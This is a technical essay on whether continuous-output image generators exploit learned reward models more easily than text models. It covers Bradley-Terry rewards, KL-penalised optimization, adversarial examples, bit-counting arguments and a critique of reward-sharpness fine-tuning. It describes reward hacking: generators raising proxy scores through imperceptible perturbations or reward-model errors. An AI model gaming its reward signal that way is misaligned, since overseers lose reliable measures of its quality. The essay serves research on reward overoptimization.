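# Whether continuous outputs make learned rewards easier to exploit than text

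## Learned rewards, image generators and adversarial examples

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or other data. Once it can imitate its training data, developers usually train it further to make its outputs more helpful, more accurate or better looking. This training requires a reward, which is a numerical score for the quality of each output, for a very large number of outputs. People cannot judge that many, so developers train a second neural network, the reward model, on a smaller set of human judgements and use it to score the outputs.

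Training against a learned reward works up to a point. With enough training, the scores often keep rising while the outputs get worse, with text becoming long-winded and flattering and images becoming garish or gaining extra limbs. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors, without improving what the score was supposed to track. Overoptimization means training past the point where real quality stops rising or begins to fall.

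Learned rewards may be easier to exploit in images and other continuous outputs than in text. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can flip an image classifier's answer. An image reward model is a similar kind of network, and many image generators can follow its gradient directly.

### From human comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained mostly on comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two outputs for a prompt. This is easier than scoring outputs on a scale. Ma, Shui and colleagues (*HPSv3*, 2025) gathered 1.17 million such comparisons over 1.08 million images for an image reward model.

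The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If x is the prompt, y₊ the output that the annotator chose and y₋ the one the annotator rejected, the training loss for a reward model r is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts a score gap into a probability. At a gap of 0, either output is equally likely to win. At a gap of 1, the first output should win about 73% of the time, and at a gap of 3, about 95%. Training widens the gap in favor of the output that annotators chose. The formula uses only gaps, so a score of 8 has no meaning by itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

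Reward models for text and images are trained the same way and use similar networks. A text reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Early image reward models adapted CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. Newer ones such as HPSv3 start from a language model that also takes images as input.

The learned reward is a proxy partly because the human comparisons behind it are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known text projects. Ma and colleagues report 76.5% for their images and 59.9% for an older image collection. The projects may not count agreement in the same way, but these figures don't suggest that human judgements of images are far noisier than judgements of text.

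The larger problem is the limited coverage of the reward model's training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong optimization drives a generator towards outputs that were rare in that data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Some gaps are visible even without optimization. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with obvious defects, such as distorted objects. HPS, a widely used human-preference reward, gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance.

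The generator trains against a proxy reward, which stands in for the gold reward, the quality one really wants. Experimenters have to approximate the gold reward with human raters or a second, often larger, reward model.

### How text and images come out of a generator

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability, the sampler draws one, and the network then runs again with that token added to its input. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, in the notation of *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026):

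p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Text is a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a finite vocabulary. The smallest possible edit swaps, adds or removes a whole token, so "cat" can't be changed gradually into "dog".

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In the version that Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, set out, training mixes a real image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε to give

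x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε,

and the network learns to predict the direction ε − x₀ from the mixture. To generate, one draws pure noise at t = 1 and follows the learned direction backwards to t = 0, where an image remains. (Strictly this is a flow model. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself, and the difference is of no consequence here.) Every number in the result can vary by an arbitrarily small amount, up to the rounding of the computer.

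Most current systems denoise in a smaller latent space rather than on pixels. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, maps images into this space, and its decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) gave as one reason that diffusion models trained on pixels spend much of their capacity on details nobody can perceive.

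Not every image generator has continuous outputs, though. *PiD* (2026), a paper on image decoders, lists several that produce images piece by piece like a language model, some of them from discrete visual codes. Diffusion models for text also exist, and their outputs are still tokens. Comparing images with text is therefore different from comparing continuous outputs with discrete ones, but most experiments don't separate the two.

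### Three ways to optimize against a reward

The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the reference model (the generator before any reward optimization), scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used best-of-16 as one of their baselines for images, and the procedure is the same for text. The method is limited because an output that the reference model produces once in a million draws will almost never appear among sixteen.

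Policy-gradient methods do change the weights, but they use nothing from the reward model except its scores. They rest on the identity

∇E[r(x)] = E[ (r(x) − b) · ∇log p(x) ],

where p(x) is the probability that the generator gives to output x, the gradient is with respect to the generator's weights, and b is a baseline, often the average score. In words: sample some outputs, make the ones that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. For a language model log p(x) is a sum over tokens and easy to compute. For a diffusion model the probability of the finished image is intractable. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, whose density has a simple formula, and the reward arrives after the last one. The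 reward can be a complete black box. Black and colleagues even trained on the size of the compressed image file.

The remaining route passes the reward's gradient back into the generator. No one can compute a gradient for human taste, but the neural network that stands in for it is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the effect of each pixel on the score. Since the decoder and the denoising steps are differentiable too, the calculation can continue down to the generator's weights. Clark and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. On a reward that predicts aesthetic ratings, their method was more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues. Passing the gradient through only the last of the 50 denoising steps gave the most improvement for the computation used. They also saw the familiar failure, in which the images improved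 at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture.

The speed difference arises because a score is one number per image, while a gradient has a signed number for each colour channel of each pixel.

With text, this route gives only approximate gradients or hints, because drawing a token is a discrete step with no derivative. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each drawn token with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary (the Gumbel-softmax relaxation), through which a gradient can flow. These blends are not real text, so the reward model has to score inputs unlike anything in its training data (*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, 2026). *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) uses gradients only to suggest token swaps, then uses the exact reward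 of the edited text to decide which to keep.

### The KL penalty and its exact optimum

With no restraint, maximizing a reward has an ugly solution. Korbak and colleagues show that the best generator under plain reward maximization puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output (or on the few that tie), and this holds even when the reward is perfect. The standard remedy is to charge the generator for moving away from the reference model:

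maximize E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref).

Here p is the generator under training, p_ref is the reference model, and KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the KL divergence, the average of log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) over outputs x drawn from p. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

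This objective has an exact solution:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*), and since a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum lies where p equals p*. Physicists have long known this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. For generators, "reward-tilted distribution" is more descriptive.

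The tilt towards higher-scoring outputs can be steep when β is small. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, but one scores higher by 1. With β = 1, the optimum makes the higher-scoring output e times as likely as the other, or about 2.7 times. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, about 22,000. If the extra point was an error in the reward, the optimum favours the wrongly scored output by that same factor. But an output with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its score.

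Korbak and colleagues derive the result for language models, and Passaro and colleagues derive the same formula for diffusion and flow models. At the exact optimum, the damage depends on the reference model, the reward and β, not on whether training used gradients or only scores. If that choice matters in practice, it must be because real training runs stop before the optimum, miss it, or drop the penalty altogether.

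The KL divergence also measures how far optimization has gone, and researchers have fitted curves of gold reward against it for language models. The measure is less precise for diffusion models because nobody can compute the KL divergence between the finished images directly. Most methods instead penalize the squared difference between the two networks' predicted directions. With suitable weights, this equals the KL divergence between the entire denoising paths, which Passaro and colleagues note is an upper bound on the one in the formula. A text model and an image model with the same reported KL may therefore not have moved equally far.

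### Adversarial examples

Let f be a classifier that assigns a label to an image x, and let ρ be a small radius. An adversarial example is an image x + δ such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ρ and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

although the right label has not changed. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the alteration, for instance as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and one chooses ρ small enough that a person sees the same picture.

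Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered and named adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest alteration that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, and for every network and every sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. In one set of altered pictures, the network labelled every image an ostrich. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. The errors come from the direction of the change, which the search found using the network's gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, later attributed the effect to the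 networks being nearly linear.

A reward model outputs a score rather than a label, so the equivalent of an adversarial example is a change with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ that greatly raises the proxy reward without changing the gold reward. Kim and Sim (2026) draw this analogy in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* and propose reward sharpness, the drop in reward that a small change to an image can cause, as a warning sign. Korbak and colleagues apply the term "adversarial examples" to language reward models as well, but the norm has no obvious counterpart for text. One could count altered tokens, but changing a single token can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

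### The claim under test

The claim is that a generator with continuous outputs will gain more proxy reward from the reward model's errors than a text generator will, given reward models of similar accuracy and a similar amount of optimization. The proposed reason is that the optimizer can exploit the reward model in the way an adversarial example exploits a classifier. This claim combines four statements, any of which could be true without the others.

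1. Continuity of the output. An image can change by any amount in any direction, so there may be a high-scoring error right beside every good image. A text has only whole-token neighbours.

2. Access to gradients. The optimizer knows which way to move each pixel and does not have to find out by trial. Hong and colleagues attribute to an earlier project, RL Diffusion, the hypothesis that gradient-based methods are more prone to reward hacking for this reason. If that is the whole story, a policy-gradient method on the same image generator should be much safer.

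3. Number of dimensions. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. If a score is roughly linear in them, shifting each by a tiny ε in its favourable direction moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. The latent space in which most generators work is much smaller, however, and a long text also offers an enormous number of combinations.

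4. Smallness of the harmful change. An adversarial example in the strict sense looks the same as the original. If the images that win undeserved reward are visibly garish or deformed, the reward model has made an error that any viewer could catch, and tiny perturbations are not needed to explain it. Clark and colleagues provide an awkward case. They trained a diffusion model, using gradients, to make a classifier label its pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on plainly visible cat-like textures.

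## The case that continuous outputs give an optimizer more ways to cheat

The argument starts from a reward model, much simpler than any in use, that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An image x gets the score w·x, where w is the list of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this linear model in 2014 to explain why classifiers have adversarial examples.

### Many small changes that add up

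If an image's score is a linear function of its pixel values, with weights w, then changing the image by δ changes the score by w·δ. When no pixel value may move by more than ε, the score rises most if each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The gain is then ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each extra pixel value adds a term to that sum, so the possible gain can grow with the size of the image even though ε stays the same.

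A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has d = 786,432 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. If all the weights have the same size and their squares add up to 1, each weight has size 1/√d. The sizes then add up to √d ≈ 887, so the aligned shift gains 887/255 ≈ 3.5.

If every value moves by the same 1/255 but in a random direction, about half of the changes raise the score and the rest lower it. They nearly cancel, so the score typically changes by only about 0.004. Both altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but choosing each direction to raise the score changes it √d ≈ 887 times as much as choosing at random.

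The figure of 3.5 depends on the scale of the weights. If the scores were Bradley-Terry scores, a difference of 3.5 would mean that the altered image is predicted to win 97% of comparisons against an original that looks identical. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale, but its value is based on weights of similar size. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, the ratio is about 710. If only one value in a hundred affects the score, it falls to about 89.

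Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in a linear model, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. An aligned shift of 0.25 per pixel raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That shift is large, but people can still read the digits. In a deep network, GoogLeNet, a shift about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file changed the network's classification of a photograph.

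### What the gradient is worth

An optimizer needs the sign of every weight to compute the aligned shift. If the reward is differentiable, one backward pass gives all 786,432 signs. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that training a network relies on the same kind of calculation, so a network that is easy to train is also easy to attack.

An optimizer that is given only scores has to find the signs by trial. It could try many random shifts and keep the best, which is a small-scale version of best-of-n. Or it could multiply each random shift by the change in score it caused, add up the results, and use the signs of the total, which is roughly what a policy-gradient method does. The options compare as follows in the linear example, with ε = 1/255 throughout.

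| Method | Images scored | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| One random shift | 1 | about 0.004, up or down |
| Best of 10,000 random shifts | 10,000 | about 0.015 |
| Signs estimated from 10,000 random shifts | 10,000 | about 0.3 |
| Signs estimated from a million random shifts | 1,000,000 | about 2.6 |
| Signs from the exact gradient | 1, plus a backward pass | about 3.5 |

After 10,000 shifts the estimated sign is right for only about 54% of the pixel values, but a slight edge in 786,432 places still raises the reward far more than the luckiest single draw. So best-of-n should be almost immune to this kind of exploitation, while a policy-gradient method should be vulnerable given enough samples. Hong and colleagues report the hypothesis that direct access to reward gradients makes hacking easier. In this example it does, because an optimizer with gradients needs fewer scored images. With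 enough scored images, an optimizer without them can exploit the reward nearly as much.

During training, a generator makes a different image each time. The best shift is the same for every image in the linear model, but it varies in a real network, so an optimizer that learns slowly from scores can only learn the part that many images share. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes an attack that computes a single noise pattern that raises a learned quality score when added to an image, whatever the image shows. A generator could in principle learn such a pattern and add it to everything it makes.

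### From the linear model to real networks

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the gain to grow in proportion to d because they held the average size of a weight fixed. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this. Developers usually scale the initial weights by 1/√d to keep the signals inside the network at a steady size. The gain then grows only as √d, so quadrupling the number of pixels doubles it. The worked example follows this correction, which is why its squared weights add up to 1.

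Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d rule holds for most standard architectures before training. In their experiments it persisted through both ordinary training and training on adversarial examples, but it weakened and eventually disappeared when they penalized large gradients strongly enough. They also found that gradients behaved quite differently on test images than on training images, and suggested that networks may return towards their untrained state away from their training data. That would be worrying in a reward model, because optimization tends to push a generator away from the reward model's training data.

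Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, varying only the resolution of the pictures. They shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 classifiers, each on a single size. They then measured the mean squared pixel change needed to fool the most robust classifier at each size on 90% of the images. Between the smallest and the largest size, the change needed fell about sixfold when the task was classifying photographs of food and more than twentyfold when it was identifying which AI generator had made a picture.

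The effect is in the direction the linear account predicts, but it is smaller. The number of values rises 39-fold between those sizes, so under the √d rule the necessary change per pixel should fall by a factor of √39, and its square by a factor of 39, if nothing else about the classifiers changed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest where a task depends on weak cues, as in identifying the generator. Judging which of two good images looks slightly better may also be such a task, though they didn't test it.

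They also tried attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label, which are closer to reward exploitation because an optimizer benefits only from errors in its favour. These attacks needed somewhat more distortion, but the difference shrank as the images grew. They leave the cause open. Several theorems derive adversarial examples from high-dimensional geometry alone, on the assumption that each class of image spreads out over the space of possible images. But real classes turned out to occupy a share of that space that shrinks at least exponentially with dimension, and the theorem they checked makes no prediction at the measured values.

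The linear account also faces a direct objection. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a line in the attack direction crosses more of these regions than a line in a random direction, and concluded that the linear explanation is false. This result rules out treating a network as one weighted sum around each image, but it is weaker evidence against the prediction about dimension, because neighbouring regions can have similar slopes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear estimate closely matched the damage they measured. An optimizer can also recompute the gradient after every step.

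All of these results concern classifiers. The models in this literature most similar to reward models are quality metrics, networks that predict how people would rate an image. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tests 15 of them against nine attacks, most of which take small steps along the metric's gradient. The attacks could raise every metric's score without improving the picture. On a scale where unaltered images score between 0 and 1, the average gain ranged from 0.10 for the most resistant metric to 2.59 for the least resistant, which is far above the range of scores for unaltered images.

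The number of pixels alone can't easily explain that 25-fold spread, since all the metrics were tested on the same images. Antsiferova and colleagues noticed that the robust metrics tended to crop or resize the image before scoring it. A metric built on CLIP, the network that matches pictures to captions, held up best against most of the step-by-step attacks. How easily an image reward can be exploited therefore depends a good deal on its design.

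### Directions that the training data never covered

A second line of theory explains why the weights would point in useless directions. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 3,072 values each.

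Melamed and colleagues studied an idealized case in which a two-layer network learns to separate two classes and all the training data lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step changes the first layer's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the part of each weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. That part affects the output only when an input lies outside the subspace.

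They prove that, with high probability, the gradient in the perpendicular directions has a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) ),

where k of the m hidden neurons are active and ℓ of the d input directions are perpendicular to the data. If half the neurons are active and 97% of the directions are perpendicular, the bound is about 0.49. Under somewhat stronger conditions they also prove that a small perpendicular change flips the network's answer, and that the same change works on many inputs. Starting from smaller weights, or penalizing large ones, reduces the problem.

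The proof doesn't carry over directly to image rewards. Real images don't lie in a flat subspace, and reward models start from networks pretrained on huge collections of pictures, so their weights are not random in most directions. But Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found something similar in CLIP. They started from random noise and followed CLIP's gradient until the image matched a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" with a similarity of at least 0.6. The optimized images still looked like noise, although real pictures typically reach only about 0.3 for a simple caption, and plain noise about 0.25.

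Salvatore and colleagues then estimated that these high-scoring images span more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, compared with about 20 for real images of the same scene. The result was similar for a caption of random letters. They argue that a region this large passes close to every image, so a small change to any image is enough to enter it. Consistent with this, classifiers with smaller high-scoring regions were harder to attack.

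CLIP is relevant because some reward models are built on it. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes PickScore, a widely used reward model, as a version of CLIP fine-tuned on about 500,000 human comparisons. Those comparisons were between finished pictures from image generators, so they provide little training signal for lowering its score on optimized noise, which no annotator saw. The CLIP result may not hold for newer reward models, such as HPSv3, that start from other networks.

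Some developers already try to protect reward models by altering the images they train on. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes, with random noise and shifts of colour and brightness added to the images. This should help keep the model from accidentally depending on brightness or grain, but it is a weak defence against an optimizer, because random noise almost never points in the direction of the gradient. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits. Training on adversarial digits reduced that error rate from 89% to 18%.

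An image generator may not be able to move its outputs in every direction. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies attacks confined to a subspace of the input. In the linear example, an optimizer limited to a random tenth of the directions would still get about a third of the gain from a change of the same length. So even a severe restriction may not remove the problem, unless the available directions happen to be ones the reward model learned well.

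### The same search over text

A text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has 100 × 49,999, or about 5 million, possible single-token replacements. Each one changes a whole token, never a fraction of one. Most put a plainly wrong word into a sentence, and a reader would notice.

With text, gradients give an optimizer only a rough guide, because a small change to a token's vector leads to a point between words, and the nearest actual word may be far away.

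For a rough comparison with the image, suppose that each possible token replacement changes the text's score by a random amount, with the same spread for every replacement, and that the changes add up. The best of the 5 million single replacements then raises the score by about five times the size of a typical change. Choosing the best token at all 100 positions gains about 40 times as much as replacing all 100 at random, but it turns the text into gibberish. The corresponding ratio for the image was 887, and the image still looked the same.

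Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that models trained to be harmless were much easier to mislead through images than through text, but attributed this partly to the weakness of the text attacks of the time. The comparison also concerns attacker-supplied inputs, whereas a generator optimized against a reward need not stay close to an original. It can rewrite an entire reply, and text rewards have failures that such rewrites can exploit.

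### Counting bits instead of pixels

Images are continuous and also contain many numbers, and the argument so far has not separated these two properties. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, separated them inside a single language model. Fort tried to force the model to continue a prompt with an arbitrary sequence of tokens, either by replacing tokens at the start of the prompt or by changing only their activations, the continuous vectors into which the model converts them.

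For the attack on activations, the longest continuation that Fort could dictate followed a simple law:

t_max = κ · f · a / n.

Here t_max is the number of output tokens at which the attack succeeds half the time, a is the number of prompt tokens whose activations it alters, and f is the fraction of the numbers in each activation vector that it may alter. The same alteration has to work on n different prompts, each with its own target. The constant κ, which differs between models, is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can control.

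Fort then explained κ by counting bits. If each activation vector consists of h numbers with p bits each, altering one vector gives the attacker h·p bits to choose. Specifying one output token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. If it takes χ bits of input to control one bit of output, then

κ = h·p / (χ · log₂V).

Fort called χ the attack resistance. If χ is roughly constant, κ should grow with the width of the vectors, not with the total size of the model. χ stayed between 15 and 25 in five models of one family, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one model from another family, χ was 49, so it is not constant across all models.

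In the 70-million-parameter model, each activation vector has 512 dimensions (h) at 16 bits each (p), so it holds 8,192 bits, while a token holds fewer than 16. To control one output token, Fort had to replace about 8 input tokens, but alter the activations of only about 1/24 of a token, almost 200 times fewer. Measured in bits, however, the token attack was more efficient. It used about 8 bits for each bit of output, while the activation attack used about 22.

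The bit count for the continuous attack is uncertain because the model stores each activation in 16 bits but, as Fort notes, probably doesn't use all of them. If about 6 were effective, the two attacks would be equally efficient. The size of the alterations was also unlimited, so these are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Still, the result is evidence that continuous inputs are easier to exploit mainly because they give the attacker more bits. Fort describes splitting text into tokens as a powerful defence, because it reduces the space an attacker can search.

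Stored images support the same conclusion, because they are not continuous either. An 8-bit file allows 256 levels for each value, and the shift in the worked example moved every value by exactly one level, so saving the image preserves the gain of 3.5 (except at values already at the top or bottom of the range, which can't move further). One could describe the image as a string of 786,432 symbols from an alphabet of 256. Unlike in text, neighbouring symbols look the same to a viewer, and the reward model also accepts values between the levels, so its gradient is a good guide to the effect of moving a value one level up or down.

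If only the number of input bits mattered, however, text would be easy to exploit too. A text of 100 tokens contains about 1,560 bits, against 6.3 million for the image. But a reward model outputs only one number, which might have 16 bits. At Fort's rate for tokens, controlling that number would take about 130 bits of input, or fewer than nine tokens. This estimate extrapolates to scores from a result about forcing specific words, and Fort's attacks used random tokens that no reader would accept. Salvatore and colleagues make a related guess that exponentially many gibberish sequences would probably lead a language model to predict any given next word.

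The case that images give an optimizer more ways to cheat is stronger if we count only the bits that a human judge would not care about. Letting each pixel value rise one level, fall one level or stay the same gives about 1.2 million bits, and the picture looks the same whatever the optimizer chooses. A text in which 20 words each have one equally good synonym gives 20 bits. This version of the argument does not require continuous outputs. It implies that an image generator limited to a set of discrete visual codes should be harder to push into invisible errors than one that can adjust every pixel, and that a long text should be easier to exploit than a short one.

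## Reward hacking as an adversarial attack on the reward model

If training exploits an image reward through changes too small to see, the score should be unusually sensitive to small changes in the generated images. Kim and Sim treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack. They measured this sensitivity while training a generator, then changed the training to avoid it.

### Reward sharpness

Their hypothesis is that a reward model agrees best with human preference where its score changes slowly between neighbouring images. They define reward sharpness as

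S₁ = average over images x of [ r(x) − min r(x + ε) ],

where the minimum is over all alterations ε with ‖ε‖ < ρ. In words, S₁ is how far the score falls at the worst image within a distance ρ. Searching the whole neighbourhood would be slow, so Kim and Sim take a single step of length ρ against the gradient g = ∇r(x):

S₁ ≈ average of [ r(x) − r(x − ρ·g/‖g‖) ].

S₁ measures how much the score falls, even though exploiting the reward model means raising it. Over a short distance the score is nearly linear, so the possible rise and fall are both about ρ·‖g‖, and S₁ is roughly a constant times the gradient's length.

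The distance here is very short if Kim and Sim measured S₁ with the radius they chose for training, ρ = 0.01. This radius is the length of the alteration over the whole image, so spread evenly over a 512 × 512 image with values from 0 to 1, it changes each value by about 0.00001. Shifting every value by one 8-bit level, which is invisible, has length 3.5, about 350 times as long. So S₁ gives the slope at the image itself, and the slope may change well before the distance at which adversarial examples usually lie.

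A reward with a steep slope is also not necessarily exploitable. A purely linear reward has the same S₁ at every image, good or bad, no matter how much an optimizer can gain from it.

### A correlation over one training run

To test the hypothesis, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT, the gradient method of Clark and colleagues, using the preference model HPSv2 as the reward. During training they recorded S₁ and the scores of two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, as proxies for human judgement. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. A linear fit on sharpness would therefore account for 64% of the variance in PickScore and 45% in ImageReward.

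These are strong correlations, but two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on CLIP's score alone and checked other reward models every 100 steps. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and another preference model, HP, by 4.4%. Over the five checkpoints, counting the start, the number of training steps correlates with HPS at −0.88 and with HP at −0.82. Step count thus predicts the decline about as well as sharpness does in Kim and Sim's run. Kim and Sim don't report whether sharpness still predicts quality once training time is held fixed, for instance by comparing sharp and flat images from the same checkpoint.

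Sharpness might also be a symptom. Training moves a generator away from the images that the reward model learned from, and this shift could both increase the gradient and make the score unreliable. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a similar account in *GARDO* (2025), in which hacking happens where the reward model is uncertain. A reward model can be uncertain, and wrong, about images even where its score is smooth.

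The choice of measure is a smaller problem. Kim and Sim mention in a footnote that they could have searched the neighbourhood in several steps, and that the one-step version correlated best with how well the reward generalized. A more thorough search would be closer to the definition of S₁. If measuring S₁ more accurately weakens the correlation, that counts somewhat against the hypothesis.

Kim and Sim acknowledge that their test is meaningful only if the reward models have different weaknesses. But HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists a bias towards oversaturated colours as common to both. When Mao, Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore, human raters found its image quality worse than the untuned model's. A judge that shares the training reward's bias will tend to miss hacking,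 so the true decline in Kim and Sim's run could be larger than PickScore suggests. The shared bias wouldn't make PickScore fall when there is no hacking, but it does make a steady or rising PickScore weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Training on the worst neighbour

Kim and Sim's remedy, RSA-FT, does not modify the reward model but changes where the generator's gradient is computed during training.

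1. Generate an image from random noise and a prompt.
2. Compute the reward's gradient at that image, and find the shift δ of length ρ that lowers the score most.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the generator's weights θ, and find the shift ε of length ρ_w that lowers the score most.
4. Generate the image again with the weights θ + ε, add δ to it, and score the result.
5. Use the gradient of that score to update the original weights θ.

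The generator therefore maximizes r( x(θ + ε) + δ ), the score of a deliberately degraded version of its image. A narrow spike in the reward adds little to this objective because the degraded version falls outside the spike.

For small ρ, the image shift has a simple interpretation. Moving a distance ρ against the gradient changes the gradient by −ρ·Hg/‖g‖, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward. Since Hg/‖g‖ is the gradient of ‖g‖, training at the shifted image is nearly the same as maximizing

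r(x) − ρ·‖∇r(x)‖,

the ordinary score minus a charge for steepness. If the reward is linear, H is zero and the image shift has no effect on training at all. It can remove exploits that depend on curvature, but not the kind in which many small changes add up along a constant slope.

The weight shift comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a technique for helping ordinary networks perform well on new data. Shifting the weights changes the picture in ways the generator can produce, which might include its composition or colours, so this half of the remedy isn't limited to invisible changes.

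### The training reward goes up as well

Kim and Sim added the remedy to four gradient methods. The version of DRaFT they used passes the gradient through only the last denoising step, while AlignProp passes it through a random number of steps, up to all of them. ReFL and DRTune shorten the gradient's path by jumping from a partly denoised image to an estimate of the finished one. All four methods trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, and the scores below are for HPD, HPSv2's own test prompts.

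| Method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 with remedy | PickScore | PickScore with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

AlignProp improved the most, and its ImageReward score also rose, from 0.032 to 0.528. Kim and Sim interpret this as a sign that reward hacking was removed, because plain AlignProp had raised the HPSv2.1 score while lowering PickScore.

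Plain AlignProp hardly raised its training reward, HPSv2.1. It gained 1.4 points over the untuned generator, whereas ReFL gained 11.4. An optimizer that has found an exploit should have a high training reward, but plain AlignProp's was the lowest of the four, which looks more like training that went badly. AlignProp sends gradients through the longest chains of denoising steps, and *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives unstable gradients as a reason to avoid such chains. Plain AlignProp also scored slightly above the untuned generator's −0.069 on ImageReward, so it got worse on only one of Kim and Sim's two judges.

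The other methods show even less sign of hacking on these prompts. The generators with more HPSv2.1 almost always have more PickScore too, right up to the top of the table. Overoptimization would show the opposite at the high end. (On another set of prompts, DrawBench, DRaFT did lower PickScore, from 21.02 to 20.96.)

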